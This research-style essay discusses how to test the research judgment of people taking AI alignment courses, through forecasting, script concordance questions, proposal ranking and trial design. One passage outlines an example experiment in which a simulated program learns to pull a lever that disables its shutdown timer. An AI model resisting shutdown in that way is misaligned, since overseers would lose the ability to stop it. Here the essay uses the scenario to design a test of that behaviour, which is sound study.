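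AI research may be even harder to predict. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language researchers pairs of methods and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. The pairs covered five topics, including alignment, and most of the researchers had published on the topic they judged. Five researchers judged each pair, and the majority was right on 48.9% of the pairs, about the same as chance. Wen and colleagues also trained a language model on past results and connected it to a paper search, and it was right on 64.4% of the pairs.

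There were only 45 pairs, so the comparison is 22 right answers against 29, and the gap could be luck. Wen and colleagues had also picked a challenging set. The best expert on each topic did better, at 60%, but they identified the best experts from answers to these same questions, which inflates that figure. The study therefore doesn't show that experts have no judgment, but it does suggest that a few weeks' training would have to achieve something that years of research don't reliably achieve, at least when people have about nine minutes per question.

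Newer models do better without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models to predict how changes to a machine learning program would affect its score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes. But no people took the test, and half of the changes were meant to make the score worse, and these may have been easier to recognise. Course participants could get forecasts from such a model, so they should make their own under supervision, without AI help.

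Experts may be better than models at knowing when they can predict a result. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, tested both on 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experts were right only about 20% of the time, and the models 14 to 26%. But experts were right about 5% of the time when they thought an outcome couldn't be predicted without running the experiment, and about 80% when they thought it clearly could. The models were right about 20% of the time whether or not they thought the outcome was predictable. A researcher who knows which results they can predict can skip those experiments and spend the money on the rest. The Brier score gives some credit for this knowledge, because people lose less by forecasting 0.5 on a question they can't answer than by making a confident guess.

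Each participant would need to forecast many experiments. Someone who correctly says 70% for experiments that succeed 70% of the time has an expected squared error of 0.21 per forecast, only 0.04 less than someone who always says 50%. Over 40 experiments, luck typically moves a person's average up or down by about 0.03. Forty forecasts are therefore too few to grade one participant, though they can be enough to compare large groups that forecast the same experiments.

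### Weighing a new piece of evidence

Medical schools use script concordance tests for questions that have no single right answer. A student reads about an uncertain case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then learns one new fact and rates how it affects that option on a scale from −2 to +2. The examiners give the same questions to a panel of experienced doctors, and students earn credit for answering as the doctors did. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, recommend a panel of 10 to 20 doctors and a one-hour test of about 60 questions on 20 cases.

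An alignment version might describe a company that plans to monitor its model with a probe that caught 95% of lies in testing. The new fact is that every lie in the tests came from a model that researchers had instructed to lie. The question is whether this makes the plan better or worse. Suppose ten experts answer as follows.

| Answer | Experts who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2, much worse | 3 | 0.5 |
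| −1, worse | 6 | 1 |
| 0, no different | 1 | 0.17 |
| +1, better | 0 | 0 |
| +2, much better | 0 | 0 |

The credit for each answer is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If six experts chose one answer, three chose another and one chose a third, the credits are 6/6, 3/6 and 1/6.

This test would cover reading results, the part of judgment that students practise least in survey courses. There is some evidence that it works in medicine. *Construct validity of script concordance testing* reports average scores of 68.9 for fourth-year medical students and 64.0 for third-years. In another comparison, general practitioners averaged 70.4 and students 64.9, though only 13 practitioners took part. Scores should rise with experience if the test measures clinical reasoning, but they would also rise if students just learned more facts or learned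 to answer the way doctors do.

The main critics are Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage, who reanalysed an existing test in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores* (2013). They found that someone who marked the midpoint of the scale for every question would have outscored most people who used the scale properly. Students could also raise their scores a great deal by avoiding −2 and +2. Lineberry and colleagues concluded that nobody should use the standard scoring method.

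For example, suppose that on one question four experts choose +1, three choose +2 and three choose 0, and that on the next four choose −1, three choose −2 and three choose 0. Marking 0 both times earns 0.75 per question. Someone who sees that the new fact matters but can't tell in which direction, and so guesses between +1 and −1, earns 0.5 on average.

This problem is especially serious when testing survey courses. Participants who leave believing that every agenda has a point may well become more cautious and mark 0 more often. Their scores would rise, and organisers would mistake this for better judgment. Publishing the score for marking 0 for every answer would make this mistake easier to notice. Organisers could also ask participants to give a reason for each answer, and have the reasons graded by someone who doesn't know which course they took.

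### Ranking proposals

Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) lists ways to get quicker feedback on research ideas. Olah suggests writing down ideas, having a respected mentor rate each from one to ten, and discussing any disagreements that remain after some thought. He warns that such feedback is generally lower in quality than feedback from trying the idea.

Organisers could test research judgment by asking participants to rank the same proposals and comparing each participant's ranking with a panel's. One measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of proposals and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. For example, a participant might rank five proposals as the panel does, except for swapping the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth. Four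 proposals are then one place out, so D is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

Ranking research ideas is probably a better way to measure judgment than rating them. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026), 48 journal editors and editorial board members sorted short pitches for management research into four grades. They barely agreed on which grade a pitch deserved, but agreed moderately about which pitches were better than others. Ranking requires only these comparisons, so judges don't have to agree on whether an idea deserves a six or a seven.

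Gong and colleagues' other results are less encouraging. A judgment of a pitch counted as right if it matched the standing of the journal that had published the finished paper. The editors were right 36.2% of the time and 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers were right 31.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If decades of experience add less than five percentage points, nobody could expect to detect the effect of a 30-hour course. A small language model trained on a few thousand examples was right 59.2% of the time, so there was a pattern to learn, but it may be a pattern in what journals tend to publish. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how well AI agents anticipate the papers a research community goes on to write, and warns that a good match doesn't mean the agents' ideas are good.

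Running every proposal would avoid relying on journals. For *rTaste*, AI agents ranked cheap experiments of their own design, and a separate program then attempted all 415. The agents' first choices matched the most valuable experiment more often than random picks would, but they weren't clearly better than choosing the experiment the agent had written down first. In a test for people, organisers should therefore shuffle the proposals and check how well a simple rule, such as always choosing the cheapest, would do.

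Organisers could also use the ranking to measure deference, much as Javdani and Chang did with economists. They would put a leading lab's name on a random half of the proposals, choosing a different half for each participant. Afterwards, they would tell everyone what they had done. If a proposal moves up two places when it carries Anthropic's name, participants are judging the name as well as the idea. A good course should reduce this effect, though not necessarily eliminate it.

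Some researchers would object to using a mentor's opinion as the standard. Christian Szegedy, whose reply Olah includes, says most of his research mistakes came from listening to respected mentors' criticism, and that most of his best work was on ideas everyone had called useless or uninteresting. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people whose unpopular ideas failed have less reason to talk about them. A test based on a panel's opinions would give researchers with unpopular ideas low scores whether or not those ideas were good.

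### Describing an experiment that someone else can run

Shah proposed testing people outside research by asking them to describe an experiment in enough detail that a programmer could start on it today. The experiment has to show an AI system with some goal pursuing a "convergent instrumental subgoal", meaning something that helps with almost any goal, such as acquiring resources or not being switched off.

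A weak answer is to train a system and see whether it resists being switched off. This leaves the programmer to decide what the system is for, how it is switched off, and what counts as resisting. A better answer specifies a small simulated world in which a program earns a point for each coin it collects. A timer switches the program off after 50 steps unless it has spent five steps walking to a lever that disables the timer. The programmer trains ten copies in this world and ten in a world where the timer does nothing. If only the first ten learn to pull the lever, they are pulling it because it keeps them running. Repeating the experiment with a different task would show whether the behaviour depends on collecting coins.

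*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses a similar but large test to measure how well AI models design experiments. The model or person being tested describes each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent writes and runs the code. They repeat this until they have used 40 hours of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn paid 24 experienced researchers to attempt the same eight problems as the models. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing and at about one thirtieth of the cost.

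The models were worse than people at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest researchers first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Markers could also check whether the plans participants describe include repeat runs and change one thing at a time.

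A course couldn't afford the full version for everyone, since the researchers' attempts cost over $9,000 each on average, mostly for their time. In a cheaper version, participants would write one page and give it to two coding agents that can't ask questions. Bansal and colleagues had two models carry out the same 66 ideas, and 58 gave nearly the same result with both. Some of the exceptions were open-ended ideas that left choices to the programmer. If two agents run noticeably different experiments from one page, the page was probably too vague. Good agents can also hide the vagueness by filling gaps sensibly, so each should list the decisions it had to make.

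But people can describe a pointless experiment precisely. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems for their test, which they say doesn't cover choosing which problems are worth solving. Participants should also write what they would conclude from each possible result and who would do something differently because of it, and a person has to mark those answers.

### When the experts disagree

Three of the four tests rely at some point on experts' opinions, and experts often disagree. In 2014 and 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent a sample of papers to two independent committees. Wen and colleagues put the agreement in 2021 at 75.8%. Because most papers are rejected, two committees could agree often even if their judgments had little in common. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers, they would agree on 62.5% by choosing at random, and at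 75.8% agreement each would still reject about half of the papers the other accepted.

Wen and colleagues' experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, only about six percentage points above chance. Each expert's own vote helps determine the majority, so five people tossing coins would agree with their group's majority 69% of the time.

Scores therefore depend on who sits on the panel. *Impact of panelists’ experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* compared the scores 985 students received when their answers were marked against different groups of 20 doctors. The median score was 69.1 against doctors still in training and 65.4 against experienced ones. Changing the panel alone moved the median by nearly four points, while the difference between third- and fourth-year students in the other study was about five.

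A panel of alignment researchers from one agenda would reward agreement with that agenda. Suppose participants learn that looking inside models caught no more planted flaws than studying their output, and must rate how this affects a plan for more interpretability work. Eight of ten interpretability researchers might answer −1, because they blame the current tools, while eight of ten scalable oversight researchers answer −2 and the other two −1. A participant who answers −1 would earn full credit from the first panel and 0.25 from the second. If the course employs interpretability researchers as both facilitators and panellists, participants' scores will rise as they pick up their facilitators' opinions.

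Mixing the panel helps only partly, because an even split gives full credit to both answers. A better method would be to keep a separate panel for each agenda and base the judgment score on questions where the panels agree. Researchers from all three agendas should agree that a detector with 98% false alarms is not ready to use, or that ten runs are too few to measure a small effect. Where the panels disagree, organisers could ask participants to predict how each panel answered. This would measure whether participants understand the agendas without requiring them to adopt one.

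Forecasts avoid this problem because the experiment shows who was right, but they only work for questions that an experiment can answer within months. Nobody can grade a participant's choice between interpretability and agent foundations, because the answer comes too late, if at all. The tests can cover choosing a question and interpreting a result. They can also check whether participants give coherent reasons for preferring an agenda, but not whether the preference is correct.

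### A trial of survey courses and bootcamps

An organiser could use these tests to compare reading with practice, since supporters of each disagree about which works better. Applicants would agree to be randomly assigned to a survey course, a bootcamp or a waiting list. Everyone would take the tests before the courses, straight afterwards and a year later.

The trial should be large enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which would put the average person on the better course at about the 62nd percentile of the other group. This difference is about half the gap between third- and fourth-year students in the medical study, so it would be a good result for a short course. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² people, or about 175, though several features of a real trial would change this number.

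| Situation | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| Basic calculation | 175 |
| First test predicts later scores fairly well (correlation of 0.6) | 112 |
| Members of each cohort of eight become slightly alike (correlation of 0.05) | 236 |
| 30% of people skip the last test | 250 |

With all three complications, each group needs about 216 people, or roughly 650 in total. BlueDot Impact could find that many for a survey course. Finding enough people for the bootcamp is harder, because 216 is eight times the size of ARENA's eighth run.

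ARENA also takes about five times as many hours as BlueDot Impact's technical course. If its participants improved more, the extra hours alone could explain it. A trial comparing reading with practice should give both groups 30 hours, which would also make the bootcamp cheaper. A trial of the courses as they exist would help someone decide which to fund, but it couldn't separate the effect of practice from the effect of extra hours.

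Organisers should ask people on the waiting list whether they read the curriculum or joined another programme in the meantime. Keeping them waiting a year would be unfair, so they could start a course after the second test. The last test would then compare only the survey course with the bootcamp.

Each round needs new questions, because the experiments used in the first round will have been published by the third. Some questions should concern an agenda that neither course covers, to show whether participants can judge unfamiliar work. Markers shouldn't know who took which course. The organisers should also announce their main measure in advance, because four tests, two follow-ups and three pairs of groups make 24 comparisons, and about one would look significant by chance even if the courses had no effect.

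Before any of this, organisers should give the tests to 25 experienced alignment researchers from several agendas and 25 new applicants, which is enough people to detect a large difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. If the researchers do no better than the applicants, as Wen and colleagues' results suggest could happen with forecasting, then either the tests don't measure judgment or experience doesn't improve it much, and organisers couldn't find out which by running a trial with 650 people.
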